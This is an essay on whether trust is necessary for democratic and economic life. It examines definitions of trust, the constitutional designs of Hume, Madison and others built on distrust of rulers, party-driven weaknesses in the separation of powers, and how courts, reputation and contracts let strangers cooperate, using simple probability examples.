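# Is trust necessary for social and political life, or can democracies run on institutionalised distrust?

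## What do trust, distrust and safeguards mean in this dispute?

Political theorists, sociologists and philosophers disagree about whether societies, and democracies in particular, depend on trust. Some hold that people could not trade, live among strangers or govern themselves unless they trusted one another and, to some degree, the officials who rule them. Others reply that democracies work because their designers expected office-holders to abuse power and used elections, divided powers, courts, audits and publicity to restrain them. They conclude that if these safeguards work, citizens can get by without trusting anybody in office.

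Mark Warren remarks in *Democracy and Trust* that until recently it was not obvious that there was an important question about democracy and trust. Jack Barbalet, in a chapter of Sasaki's *Trust in Contemporary Society* (2019), dates sociologists' firm interest in trust to the 1980s, and finds that scholars writing about "trust" before 1950 mostly meant corporate trusts and the laws against them. Scholars have never settled on a shared vocabulary, and part of their disagreement about whether democracy needs trust is over what to call trust.

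### One car, two sellers

Suppose Ruth buys a used car from Tom, a friend of fifteen years, who tells her the gearbox is sound. She doesn't ask for the service record or pay a mechanic to check it. Now suppose she instead buys the same model from a dealer she has never met, under a twelve-month warranty. If the gearbox fails, the dealer must repair it or take the car back, and a court will make him do so if he refuses.

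To rely on a person, an institution or a device is to act on the expectation that it will behave in a certain way, whatever its motives. To trust someone is to rely on them in the belief that they will take one's interests or their commitments seriously, while being open to betrayal. Suppose Ruth buys a car from Tom, whom she trusts, and the gearbox fails. If Tom knew about the fault, he has betrayed her, whereas she might only have relied on a dealer, and would then be annoyed at him for hiding the fault and bill him for the repair, but not feel betrayed.

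Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) also distinguishes trust from reliance, observing that "we can still rely where we no longer trust." Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had slept in one morning, they would have had reason to be disappointed but not to feel let down. In another of her examples, somebody has poisoned food on a shop's shelves. The neighbourhood may have to go on buying there, relying now on the security guards and on the shopkeeper's fear for his profits.

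Tom's trustworthiness is the competence and motives that make Ruth's trust in him well placed. He may be honest but know nothing about gearboxes. This is one reason philosophers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* explains, usually treat trust as a three-place relation in which A trusts B to do X. Ruth can sensibly trust Tom to admit to a collision without trusting him to recognise the sound of a worn bearing.

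Suppose next that the dealer offers no warranty, and two of Ruth's colleagues tell her that he sold them cars with wound-back odometers. She now distrusts him, which means she has a settled expectation that he is incompetent or will act against her interests. If she instead knows nothing about him and pays a mechanic to inspect the car, she mistrusts him, which means she withholds judgement and checks without assuming bad intent. It is also possible to neither trust nor distrust someone. The philosopher Karen Jones, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust*, calls the two "contraries but not contradictories". A chapter in *The Routledge Handbook of Trust and Philosophy* (2020) points out that distrusting people involves thinking badly of them, whereas it is no insult to decide that someone cannot be relied on to be gregarious.

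Some authors don't distinguish distrust from mistrust. The introduction to *Whom Can We Trust?*, a collection from the Russell Sage Foundation's research project on trust, recommends "skepticism or a healthy level of distrust", but much of what this phrase covers there is closer to mistrust.

A safeguard is any rule, check or procedure that limits the harm a person or system can do if it turns out to be untrustworthy. The warranty and the mechanic's inspection are both safeguards. Safeguards are in tension with trust, because trusting people means leaving them some freedom. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, past a certain threshold, the more one monitors and constrains people, the less one trusts them. If Ruth asked Tom to sign a warranty, he might well wonder what he had done to make her distrust him.

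### Three accounts of trust

The main definitions in the literature all make the sale between friends a case of trust. They come apart over the dealer.

Baier's first approximation is that trust is "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". The truster hands over something she cares about and some discretion over how to look after it. In her Tanner Lectures, *Trust*, Baier (1991) describes trust as an alternative to vigilance and the threat of sanctions. She imagines a wife who counts on her husband's fidelity because she controls the money and has reliable spies. The wife relies on her husband but doesn't trust him, and much the same is true of Ruth and a dealer who repairs gearboxes only because a judge would make him. On this account, a market that ran entirely on warranties would contain very little trust.

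Such a market would not necessarily be worse. Baier insists that exploitation and conspiracy thrive on trust, as justice and fellowship do, and that the members of a death squad may be wholly trustworthy colleagues. Showing that a practice needs trust is therefore not enough to show that we should want more trust.

Critics argue that goodwill, as her account uses it, is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. People seem to trust strangers without supposing that the strangers wish them well, and a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Jones at one point widened "goodwill" to include conscientiousness, then gave this up because the word had become a catch-all for any positive motive. The definition matters for politics because hardly anyone supposes that a tax inspector feels warmly towards them. If conscientiousness counts as goodwill, a citizen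 may trust the inspector; otherwise she only relies on him.

The political scientist Russell Hardin's account of trust does not require warmth. In a passage from his 2002 book *Trust and Trustworthiness*, which InterPARES Trust reproduces, he argues that I trust you because I think you have reasons of your own to take my interests seriously, and your reason is that you want our relationship to continue. Your interests then "encapsulate" mine, so this is called trust as encapsulated interest. A dealer who depends on repeat customers can be trusted in this sense, but not one who will never see Ruth again and honours the warranty only to stay out of court.

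In 2005 Hardin, writing with Karen Cook and Margaret Levi, defined trust more loosely than he had in 2002. Woodruff (2008), in *Book review*, quotes the new definition, under which trust exists when one party believes that the other "has incentive to act in his or her interest" or takes those interests to heart. Fear of a lawsuit is an incentive, so the 2005 wording, read literally, makes the warranty a source of trust, whereas the 2002 wording made it a substitute for trust. Woodruff doubts that incentives can make anyone take another's interests to heart. According to Farrell's *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, Hardin also held that trust does not apply when one person holds a gun to another's head, however sure the gunman is of being obeyed. Presumably, a warranty whose enforcement was equally certain would not involve trust either.

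The usual objection to Hardin is that what he calls trustworthiness is only reliability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an employer who treats the women on his staff well because he wants to keep them near him for his sexual daydreams. He values the relationship and looks after most of their interests, which should make him trustworthy on Hardin's terms, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew his motive. The objection seems right about character. It weakens Hardin's account less as an explanation of why strangers who know little about each other's motives manage to do business.

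The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann also uses the example of a second-hand car in *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* (2000), where he separates trust from confidence by asking whether a person sees a choice. Someone who leaves the house every morning without a weapon, never considering the alternative, has confidence that nobody will attack him, and if somebody does, he blames the world. Someone who buys a used car is trusting, because she knows it may be a "lemon" and could have kept her money, and if it goes wrong she regrets her own decision. Luhmann adds that the possible damage must be greater than the advantage sought, since otherwise the decision is a matter of rational calculation. Buying a stranger's car without a warranty therefore requires trust, even if there is no goodwill or lasting relationship between buyer and seller, while a warranty that covers the whole loss makes the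 purchase a matter of calculation. Even with that warranty, Ruth relies on the courts still sitting next year and on money keeping its value, but this is confidence, because she never chose to depend on either.

Baier (1997) would not accept the dividing line between trust and confidence. In *Response to Olli Lagerspetz*, she denies that trust has to begin with a voluntary act, or that the truster has to think about the possibility of betrayal. Warren, in practice, also uses "trust" in this broader sense. He writes that a person unwilling to trust strangers in the street not to mug him could not leave his house, which is almost exactly the case that Luhmann classifies as confidence.

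Whether a country runs on trust can depend on how trust is defined. If people bought everything under warranty and the courts enforced every warranty, they would be cooperating with little trust by Baier's definition. By Luhmann's, they would show little trust but a great deal of confidence. By the 2005 wording, their laws would produce a great deal of trust.

### Trust in whom, and distrust by whom

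Ruth's trust in Tom is trust between acquaintances, built on fifteen years of evidence. Social trust is trust in people in general, including strangers and fellow citizens. Pollsters measure it by asking whether "most people can be trusted". Political trust is citizens' trust in governments, officials and public institutions. A person can have plenty of one kind and none of another. Trust that extends only to one's family or ethnic group may even work against social trust. In Warren's summary, the political scientist Eric Uslaner argues that such trust hardens group identities against outsiders and makes conflicts harder to settle democratically.

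Scholars disagree about whether political trust is really trust. Hardin doubts that ordinary citizens can know enough about officials to trust them. The sociologist Claus Offe, whose chapter Warren summarises, agrees that trusting an institution is as meaningless as trusting one's bicycle, since neither can reciprocate. But he gives the phrase "trust an institution" another meaning, which is to know that its rules and values make sense and that the people inside it regard them as binding. This knowledge gives a citizen grounds for trusting those people though she has never met them. Ruth knows nothing about the judge who might hear her claim against the dealer, but she knows what a court is for and roughly how judges understand their duties.

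Distrust can be an attitude, meaning what a citizen feels or believes about particular people, or a principle for designing rules. The principle is usually called institutionalised distrust, which means designing rules and bodies on the assumption that office-holders may be incompetent or corrupt, whatever anyone feels about them. A law that obliges every car dealer to give a warranty applies to the honest ones too. Its drafters need not have thought badly of any particular dealer, and Ruth can be fond of hers. Similarly, a finance minister who has to submit her accounts to an auditor has no reason to take offence. *Whom Can We Trust?* recommends institutionalised distrust of government but also warns that widespread, deep distrust among citizens can undermine the state's own arrangements. These positions are consistent only because the first concerns how to write rules and the second concerns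 what people believe.

### What "necessary" could mean

The classic statement that trust is necessary comes from *Philosophy of money*, first published in 1900 by the German sociologist Georg Simmel: "Without the general trust that people have in each other, society itself would disintegrate." He reasoned that very few relationships rest entirely on what one person knows for certain about another, and that few would last if trust were not at least as strong as proof. Simmel was discussing coins, and he liked the inscription on those of Malta, *non aes sed fides* (not bronze but faith). People cannot test the metal in every coin they receive, so they must have confidence in the government that issued it, and they must also believe that somebody else will take the coin tomorrow at the same value.

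How much this proves depends on what Simmel meant by "trust". He also used the word for a farmer's belief that his field will bear grain this year as it did in earlier years, which he called "a weak form of inductive knowledge". A field cannot betray anyone, so the farmer only relies on it. Simmel thought that trust in a person also includes a readiness to believe in them that resembles religious faith. He found a trace of this readiness in people's acceptance of money, but conceded that they accept it largely through simple induction. Frederiksen, in *Trust*, connects the inductive part with what Luhmann calls confidence.

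Barbalet, in Sasaki's volume, thinks "confidence" would have been a better translation of Simmel's term than "trust". His reason is that "trust" in 1900 usually referred to a form of corporate governance, which is weak support because it concerns English usage and Simmel wrote in German. The examples of the farmer and the coins support the translation better. Barbalet's objection to the idea behind Simmel's sentence is stronger. He argues that relationships often survive betrayal because people who depend on each other in practical ways cannot simply leave, so they carry on with distaste. Simmel's argument does establish that a society needs an enormous amount of reliance beyond what anyone can prove, but it does not establish that a society needs the kind of trust Ruth has in Tom.

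Warren, by contrast, observes that liberalism, and later liberal democracy, "emerged from the distrust of traditional political and clerical authorities", and that more democracy has meant more oversight of authorities and less trust in them. He argues that trust assumes the other side has no serious motive to do harm, and that this assumption is undermined when interests or identities conflict, which is also when a matter becomes political. He does not conclude that democracy can do without trust. Citizens have little time and even less knowledge, so if they can safely trust some institutions, they can spend their attention on those they have good reason to distrust.

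The two claims barely overlap, because Simmel wrote about trust in people in general and Warren about trust in rulers. A society could need social trust and still prosper by distrusting its government. "Necessary" also has several meanings in this dispute, and the evidence for each is different.

A single clear case would show that people can cooperate without trust, and Ruth's warranty looks like one. So do the medieval Maghribi traders described in *Whom Can We Trust?*, who did business over long distances under shared rules. A trader who cheated stood to lose income, status and friends. Baier's answer is that even forced labourers must trust the overseer with the whip to do his part. But by her own distinction between trust and reliance, they rely on the whip without trusting the overseer.

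Whether institutions can start without trust is a historical question. The people who agreed on the first warranty law had no such law to protect them. Liberal institutions grew out of distrust of kings and clergy, which shows that distrust can motivate people to build institutions, but not how much the builders had to trust each other.

An arrangement might also begin in fear or the hope of profit and then fail to last. The trust that matters for its survival may be only basic democratic trust, which is the confidence that political opponents and public officials will follow the ground rules of democracy.

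Finally, institutions might survive without trust but work worse. Warren suggests that a society rich in trust can probably manage with fewer regulations and deal with more contingencies. Luhmann thought that complex societies need confidence for people to take part at all, and trust for people to make the best use of their opportunities. Ruth's purchase from Tom took an afternoon, while the dealer added the cost of the warranty to the price of the car. If that holds generally, trust is valuable in the way good roads are. A survey showing that governments perform worse where trust is low would support this claim, but it would be almost no evidence about whether cooperation is possible without trust.

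## Why did early constitutional thinkers design government around distrust?

Between 1689 and 1798, writers in England, Scotland, France and the United States argued that the power of rulers should be limited even if most rulers are decent. They thought that power tempts people who would otherwise behave well, and that a constitution has to survive whoever takes office under it. So they looked for safeguards that would still work under bad rulers, such as divided powers, elections and (in Jeremy Bentham's case) publicity.

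### Why good rulers are not enough

In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke argued for separating the power to make laws from the power to enforce them. People who held both could exempt themselves from the laws and shape them to their own advantage, which Locke thought too great a temptation for "human frailty, apt to grasp at power". He preferred an assembly whose members meet, pass laws and then go home to live under them. A member who votes for a cruel tax will have to pay it, so he has a reason to be careful even if he is no better than anyone else.

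Locke described political power as something people hand over with an "express or tacit trust" that their governors will use it for the people's good. He also accepted that rulers need some discretion, because no law can foresee everything. If a house is on fire, for example, somebody may have to pull down an innocent neighbour's house to stop the flames spreading. Locke called this discretion prerogative, "the power of doing public good without a rule".

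Locke worried that people who give a ruler unlimited power because they trust him also give it to his successors, whom they have never met. The English had let their best princes act outside the law because the results were plainly good. Later princes then cited those acts as precedents and used the same powers for themselves. Locke therefore endorsed the saying that the reigns of good princes have always been the most dangerous to their people's liberties. If, purely for illustration, each ruler independently had a 95% chance of being good, the chance that ten in a row were all good would be only about 60%.

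Thomas Jefferson argued in 1798 that elections do not solve this problem, even though voters can choose people they trust and dismiss those who disappoint them. He was responding to the Alien and Sedition Acts, passed that year by a Congress dominated by the Federalist party. One of the acts let the President order foreigners out of the country on his own suspicion, without a jury, a public trial or a chance to confront witnesses. Jefferson, who was Vice President and belonged to the opposing party, was the main author of a protest that the Kentucky legislature adopted that November. It passed with one dissenting vote in the House and none in the Senate, according to the Kentucky Historical Society's *Moments in Kentucky Legislative History*.

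The ninth resolution, in the American Battlefield Trust's *Kentucky Resolutions*, calls confidence "every where the parent of despotism" and holds that free government is founded in jealousy, which then also meant suspicious watchfulness. Its complaint is against elected legislators, whom it repeatedly calls "the men of our choice". In *Extract from Thomas Jefferson's Fair Copy of the Kentucky Resolutions of 1798*, Jefferson concludes that in questions of power we should hear no more of "confidence in man" and should bind him with "the chains of the constitution". But the resolution also refers to people "whom we are obliged to trust with power", and Jefferson wanted to limit how much voters entrust to officials while recognising that they must entrust something.

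### Hume's knaves

David Hume put the argument in its best-known form in *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741). Political writers, he said, had made it a maxim that anyone designing the checks of a constitution should suppose every man "a knave" who pursues only his private interest. The designer should then make it in each man's interest to serve the public. Otherwise, Hume argued, people's liberties and possessions depend on the goodwill of their rulers, which he considered no protection at all. Alexander Hamilton later borrowed the maxim, according to the National Constitution Center's introduction to Hume's essay.

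Hume accepted the maxim but found it odd that something could be "true in politics" and yet "false in fact". His first explanation was that people behave worse in groups. Honour restrains a man acting alone, but when he acts for his party he is sure of its approval and soon learns to despise what his opponents say about him. His second was that assemblies decide by majority, so if self-interest moves 51 of 100 members, the assembly will act as if the 49 honest members were not there.

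Russell Hardin, in *Liberal Distrust* (2002), reads Hume's maxim as risk aversion rather than a low opinion of people. People insure their houses for the same reason, without expecting them to burn down. Montesquieu is harder to read this way. Liberty Fund's *Montesquieu and the Separation of Powers* attributes to him a rather gloomy view of human nature, in which people tend towards selfishness, pride, envy and the pursuit of power. But both Hume and Montesquieu recommended dividing power, which suggests that the case for doing so doesn't depend on a low opinion of people.

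A little algebra shows why. Let p be the probability that an office-holder behaves well. Let G be what people gain by trusting one who does, and L what they lose by trusting one who does not, with not trusting him counted as zero. On average, trusting pays when

p × G > (1 − p) × L,

which rearranges to

p > L / (G + L).

Suppose that well-placed trust in government brings a gain of 1, because decisions are quicker and administration is cheaper, while betrayal brings a loss of 99, because a tyrant is very hard to remove. Trust is then worthwhile only if the probability that an official is honest exceeds a threshold of 99/100, or 0.99. If 98 officials in every 100 were honest, trusting them without safeguards would still bring an average loss of 1 (0.98 − 1.98 = −1). These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that the argument needs to assume little about human nature.

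The possible loss is so much larger than the possible gain that even a designer indifferent to risk would demand 99% reliability. The formula compares only average results, so a risk-averse designer, who prefers a sure thing to a gamble with the same average result, would demand more.

Between private people, by contrast, the possible gain from trust is often larger than the possible loss. Suppose a new neighbour asks to borrow Ruth's ladder. If he is honest, she gains a neighbour who will take in her parcels and feed her cat, valued at 3. If he is not, she loses a ladder, valued at 1. She should therefore lend it if she thinks the chance that he is honest is above 1/4, even if he will probably keep it. Hardin concedes that between individuals, distrust often does more harm than misplaced trust. Hume's maxim is therefore poor advice about neighbours, even for someone who thinks it wise for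 constitutions.

The formula treats p, G and L as fixed, but in politics all three can change. If Locke and Hume are right, giving someone more power raises L and also lowers p, because he faces more temptation and has a party ready to excuse him. Safeguards such as courts and regular elections reduce L. If they cut it from 99 to 4, the threshold for p falls from 0.99 to 0.8, and people can reasonably give office to someone they are only fairly sure about. This assumes that the safeguards don't themselves lower p. They would if the economist Bruno Frey is right that constitutions written for knaves drive out civic virtue.

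### Setting ambition against ambition

Telling officials not to abuse their power does little to stop them. Montesquieu, in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), thought that anyone with power will push it as far as it will go, so "power should be a check to power". He distinguished the powers to make laws, carry out public decisions and judge individual cases. If the same person makes the laws and judges cases, he can decide what the law is after he has seen who is on trial. Montesquieu's test of political liberty was partly psychological, in that government should be set up so that nobody need fear anybody else.

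When Americans debated their proposed constitution in 1787 and 1788, opponents complained that it mixed the three powers. The President could veto laws, for instance, and the Senate could try impeachments. Madison, in *Federalist, no. 47*, agreed that gathering all three powers in the same hands, even elected ones, is "the very definition of tyranny". But he argued that Montesquieu had objected only to one department holding the whole power of another. The British constitution, which Montesquieu admired, let the king veto laws and appoint judges.

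James Madison found that no state constitution kept the branches of government completely apart. Virginia's constitution declared that they should be "separate and distinct", yet its legislature chose the governor and filled the principal executive and judicial offices. He concluded that no state had adequately provided for maintaining in practice the separation it had set out on paper.

A week later, *The Federalist No. 51* set out the provision he had in mind. Hamilton and Madison both claimed the essay, but according to Founders Online's edition, the internal evidence strongly favours Madison. Its central idea is that each branch of government needs both the legal means to resist the others and a personal motive to use them: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." A senator who enjoys being powerful will defend the Senate's powers because they are also his own, even if he doesn't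 care about liberty.

Several rules follow from this idea. The members of one department should have as little say as possible in choosing the members of another, and none should depend on another for their pay. Madison made an exception for judges, whom the other departments appoint for their expertise. He argued that permanent tenure soon destroys any sense of obligation to those who appointed them. Because the legislature is naturally the strongest department, it should have two houses chosen in different ways. Power is also split between the states and the federal government, which Madison called a "double security". He hoped that a large republic would contain so many interests and sects that a majority could seldom unite for an unjust purpose.

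Branches of government that decide independently can together be a reliable check on abuse, even if each is fairly unreliable alone. Suppose an abuse, such as jailing newspaper editors for criticising the President, requires the consent of three branches, and each has a 10% chance of consenting. If they decide independently, the chance that all three consent is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand.

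None of these writers thought this machinery could work if everyone were a knave. Montesquieu wrote that fear or force of law can sustain a despotism or a monarchy, but that a popular state needs "one spring more", which is virtue. Hume asked why the House of Commons of his day did not take over the whole constitution, since it could have done so by denying the king money. He answered that the Crown had so many jobs to give away that it could always command enough votes, "when assisted by the honest and disinterested part of the house". The votes of self-interested members were apparently not enough. The Federalist essays are inconsistent on the same point, as Ahrens (2020) observes in *Democratic Trust and the Limits of Distrust in Democracy*. They describe the people as factious and passionate in some places and as reasonable and virtuous in others.

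### When one party holds every branch

The 0.1% figure depends on the branches deciding independently. They stopped doing so a little over ten years after Madison's essay, when a Federalist Congress passed the Sedition Act, a Federalist President signed it, and Federalist judges sent editors to prison under it.

Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes built a general objection on this weakness in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (*Harvard Law Review*, 2006). NYU Law Magazine's *A Theory of Government Reenvisioned* summarises their argument that the main competition in government is between parties rather than branches. Madison expected a member of Congress to defend Congress because her own power depended on it. But if she belongs to the President's party, his success helps her win re-election and pass the laws she wants, so her ambition gives her a reason to protect him. Congress therefore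 barely checks the President when his own party controls it, but does so vigorously when the other party is in control.

Suppose a shared party makes the three branches act as one 20% of the time. In those cases the chance of consent is 10%, the same as for a single branch, and in the other 80% it is still 0.1%. The overall chance is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.0208, or about 2.1%, roughly 21 times the original figure. Adding a fourth branch would barely reduce it, because almost all the risk comes from the times when the branches act together. Even a party that united the branches only 1% of the time would nearly double the original risk.

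Hume's remark about party and honour anticipated part of this objection. Montesquieu was less worried about party hatred. He thought it would last forever between England's two parties but do little harm, because citizens would rush to support the weaker side and individuals frequently changed parties. This balancing depends on people being willing to switch. Pildes (2011), in *Why the Center Does Not Hold*, finds the two American parties more radically separated than at any time since the late nineteenth century.

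Some evidence counts against Levinson and Pildes. David Mayhew, in *Divided We Govern* (1991), counted important laws and high-publicity congressional investigations between 1946 and 1990. He found about as many when one party held both Congress and the presidency as when control was split. If members simply shielded presidents of their own party, one-party control should have produced far fewer investigations. Still, American parties were unusually loose in that period, and conservative southern Democrats often voted with Republicans, so Mayhew's results may be weak evidence about parties as disciplined as the ones Pildes describes.

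Another reply is that party loyalty shows officials failing at their jobs, and that the design itself is sound. The Constitutionalist's *Separation of Powers?* (2021) argues that members of Congress ought to protect their institution's power, and that when they defend it only against presidents of the other party, the separation of powers has broken down. This is a fair criticism of the members, but it weakens the defence of Madison, because his scheme was supposed to work on ambition, without requiring anyone to put duty before advantage. The same problem affects a remedy quoted on the constitutional law blog Balkinization (2006), in which the columnist David Broder reports the view of the political scientists Thomas Mann and Norman Ornstein that Congress needs new members committed to it as an institution. Congress may need such people, but a constitution that works only when it has them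 depends on their sense of duty, which Hume told constitutional designers not to rely on.

Levinson and Pildes preferred to change the rules. They suggested, among other things, giving the minority party its own powers to investigate the government. This would apply Madison's method to parties, because people with a motive to look for abuses would also have the means. In an abstract posted on Election Law Blog, Stephen Gardbaum extends the argument to every form of government and adds that the voting system matters because it shapes the parties. For example, a system that produces coalitions puts rivals in the same cabinet, where they have reasons to watch each other.

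Madison's "double security" may also have survived better than the rest of his scheme, because the party that loses in Washington nearly always governs some of the states. Jessica Bulman-Pozen argued in *Partisan Federalism* (2014) that states now check the federal government largely for partisan reasons. Kentucky's 1798 resolutions against the Alien and Sedition Acts fit her description well.

Changing the parties would not fix another problem. The calculation was based on an abuse needing everyone's consent, but a president can often act first and leave the other branches to stop him, so that doing nothing counts as consent. Wald (2007), a retired chief judge of the federal appeals court in Washington, argued that Congress had let its way of working decay so far that it lacked the cohesion to resist an overbearing executive even if it wanted to. A Congress this weak might object to nine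 abuses in ten and still prevent very few of them.

### Who should be the referee?

If the elected branches can combine, somebody outside them has to decide when they have gone too far. The Kentucky Resolutions assigned that decision to the states, arguing that the federal government could not be the final judge of its own powers. Since the parties to the constitutional compact had no common judge, each state had "an equal right to judge for itself". Only Virginia supported the resolutions. The proposal moved unchecked discretion from one set of politicians to another, since a state legislature judging its own dispute with Congress is no more impartial than Congress.

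The more familiar answer is to give the job to judges. But judges also have power, and in the United States federal judges are unelected and hard to remove. The law professor John Hart Ely tried to deal with this in *Democracy and Distrust* (1980). He argued that courts should police the political process and leave its results alone, much as a football referee penalises cheating but doesn't disallow a goal because he thinks the other side deserved to win.

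Ely thought that the political process fails in two ways. In one, the people in power block the channels of political change so that they can stay in power. Alabama's legislature, for example, went about sixty years without redrawing its districts, until some state senators represented around forty times as many people as others. The legislators who would have had to approve a fairer map owed their seats to the old one, so voters could not fix the problem by voting. The Supreme Court ordered a change in 1964, and on Ely's theory it was right to do so.

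The other failure occurs when everyone can vote, but a majority systematically disadvantages a minority out of hostility or prejudice. Madison had hoped that the number of interests in a large country would prevent this. Ely wanted judges to step in when a majority did this anyway. He thought they should keep out when no such failure had occurred, even if they disliked the law. He criticised the Supreme Court's 1973 abortion decision, *Roe v. Wade*, on these grounds, although he favoured liberal abortion laws.

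Ely distrusts each institution where it is likely to go wrong. Legislators are bad judges of the rules for their own elections, and judges have no special authority on which values a society should hold. The usual objection, which Laurence Tribe made in the same year, is that judges cannot tell whether the process is fair without relying on their own values. Legislatures always vote against burglars, and nobody thinks this shows prejudice. To say that a law against gay couples is different, a judge has to hold that there is nothing wrong with being gay, which is a value judgment. The objection seems right to me about prejudice, but it is much weaker against Ely's other category, because a judge hardly needs a moral theory to see what was wrong with Alabama's map.

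### What a restrained government leaves undone

Safeguards that stop bad laws also stop good ones. Suppose that each of three branches has a 60% chance of approving a badly needed reform. If they decide independently, the reform has about a 22% chance of passing (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). If a shared party leads them to decide together 20% of the time, the chance rises to about 29%. So the party loyalty that weakens the checks also makes government better able to act.

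Hardin admits that this has seriously harmed Americans. A government limited by distrust failed to act on slavery, race and poverty. The original Constitution barred Congress from prohibiting the import of enslaved people before 1808. In 1883 the Supreme Court, acting as a check on Congress, struck down a law against racial discrimination in inns, theatres and trains. In 1922 the House of Representatives passed a bill against lynching, and southern senators blocked it with a filibuster. Limits on federal power did not consistently favour one cause. The fifth Kentucky resolution defended immigrants by citing the clause that protected the slave trade, because the clause refers only to "such persons" as the states think proper to admit.

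These cases show that the weakest number in the threshold calculation is the gain of 1, which assumes that a good government is only a minor convenience. For someone enslaved in Georgia in 1800, a federal government that could and would free her would have done as much good as a tyrant could do harm to anybody else. If G is 99 rather than 1, the threshold falls from 0.99 to 0.5. She might reasonably have taken that bet, while a prosperous Boston merchant who wanted little from the government except to be left alone would have been right to refuse it. The case for designing government around distrust is strongest for people who are fairly well off and fear losing what they have. That doesn't refute it, since the poor and the powerless also suffer terribly under tyrants, but it does mean that the people drafting a constitution may set the threshold too high for everyone else.

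Distrust can also spread beyond the institutions that were meant to contain it. When a president vetoes a bill that one party considers vital, that party's voters see the veto as sabotage, while the other party's voters see it as a constitutional check on a rash majority. Ahrens gives a harder case, in which a president acts like a tyrant and Congress declines to impeach. Citizens may then stop trusting the president and the legislators, and later begin to doubt whether they can trust the neighbours who voted for them.

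## Can people cooperate without trusting one another?

Hume and Madison wanted safeguards that would work whether rulers were good or bad. Cook, Hardin and Levi, in *Cooperation Without Trust?* (2005), extend this reasoning to buyers and sellers, employers and staff, and doctors and patients. They argue that most cooperation in large societies rests on reliable institutions, and that a society can function well even if its members trust each other very little. They accept that trust is useful in many relationships and can complement institutions, but they think institutions are generally more dependable. They also think distrust sometimes does good, because people who fear being cheated set up arrangements that make cheating unprofitable.

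The thesis is hard to assess on its authors' own 2005 definition of trust, because fear of a lawsuit then counts as grounds for trust, and hardly any cooperation without trust is left to discuss. The philosopher Lawrence Becker, whom Farrell discusses in *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, complained that trust based on calculations of interest is only knowledge and power. Farrell thinks this over-simplifies, but the thesis makes most sense if trusting someone requires more than expecting them to fear a lawsuit.

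### A deal with a stranger

Suppose Ruth is thinking of buying a car from a dealer whom she has never met and will never see again. If she walks away, neither of them gains anything. If she pays and the car is sound, each gains 5. If he sells her a wreck, she loses 10 and he gains 15. Let p be the probability, in her view, that he is honest. Buying is better on average than walking away when

5p − 10(1 − p) > 0, or p > 2/3.

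This is the same threshold, L / (G + L), that applied to office-holders, with a gain of 5 and a loss of 10. A dealer who cares only about money will cheat to get 15 instead of 5. If Ruth expects that, she keeps her money, and each of them misses a gain of 5.

Now add a court that makes a cheat pay a penalty F with probability q. Cheating earns the dealer 15 − qF on average and honesty still earns him 5, so honesty is his best choice when

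15 − qF < 5, or qF > 10.

With a penalty of 40, the court has to catch more than one cheat in four to deter cheating. Ruth now needs a belief about q, but not about the dealer's character. Even a dishonest dealer will sell her a sound car if he knows roughly how often the court catches cheats and has enough money to fear a fine. A dealer close to bankruptcy may cheat her anyway.

Ruth may be unsure about the court too. If she assumes that the dealer will cheat whenever q is below a quarter, she should buy only if she is more than two-thirds sure that q is higher. The earlier threshold now applies to her confidence in the court. This is still a great improvement, because one belief about the courts covers every dealer in the country, while fifteen years of evidence about Tom apply only to him. It doesn't explain what keeps the judges honest.

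Even a weak court helps if the penalty goes to the victim. Suppose it catches one cheat in five and makes him pay Ruth 40. A crook will still cheat, since he expects 15 − 8 = 7, which is more than 5. But Ruth's average loss from being cheated falls from 10 to 2, and she should buy when

5p − 2(1 − p) > 0, or p > 2/7.

She still needs some confidence that the dealer is honest, but only 29% instead of 67%. *Whom Can We Trust?* describes the state's role similarly. By insuring people against failed trust, the state lets strangers start with small risks and learn about each other as they go.

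### Ways of making honesty pay

Penalties don't come only from courts. In a small community, someone who cheats may also lose customers and friends. The dealer earns an extra 10 by cheating Ruth, but each later deal he loses costs him 5, so he does better to be honest if gossip would lose him more than two deals. Adam Smith explained merchants' honesty in much the same way, observing that a dealer who may make twenty contracts in a day "is afraid of losing his character" (quoted in a review from FEE, the Foundation for Economic Education).

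An experiment in Kampala, Uganda, supports the idea that communities secure cooperation through sanctions. According to *Whom Can We Trust?*, James Habyarimana and colleagues used several games to find out why people there cooperate more readily with members of their own ethnic group. They found that people did so because group members expected each other to contribute and could punish those who did not. There was little sign that people cared more about their own group or thought its members more competent.

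Reputation doesn't deter cheating when news doesn't travel or the cheat doesn't care what people think. According to the same volume, the person who exploits a new immigrant is often a fellow countryman on whom the newcomer depends. The newcomer takes a shared origin as a sign of trustworthiness, but the exploiter may no longer belong to any community that would punish him.

Reputation is also the least clear example of cooperation without trust, because most shopkeepers probably have two reasons to be honest. If the dealer wants Ruth to come back, her interests have become part of his, which is what Hardin meant by trust. He may also be honest because her neighbours would hear if he cheated her, and to that extent she is relying on gossip.

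Enforceable contracts let people deal with strangers whose neighbours they will never meet, and enforcement doesn't always require a judge. In a comment printed by Cook and colleagues' publisher, the economist Oliver Williamson points out that the parties often design their own supports for a contract, which economists call credible commitments. For example, the dealer could leave a deposit of 11 with a third party, who would give it to Ruth if the car turned out to be a wreck. Cheating would then earn him 4, so he would prefer the 5 from an honest sale.

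The best historical evidence for the thesis comes from lending. In a chapter of *Whom Can We Trust?*, Philip Hoffman, Gilles Postel-Vinay and Jean-Laurent Rosenthal studied more than a hundred French credit markets between 1740 and 1899. If social trust makes lending possible, markets should have done better in places with more social capital, meaning the networks and associations through which people are supposed to learn to trust each other. Hoffman and his colleagues found little evidence of this. Economic conditions explained lenders' behaviour at least as well, and trust mattered only where formal institutions were weak, for instance because of corruption or civil unrest.

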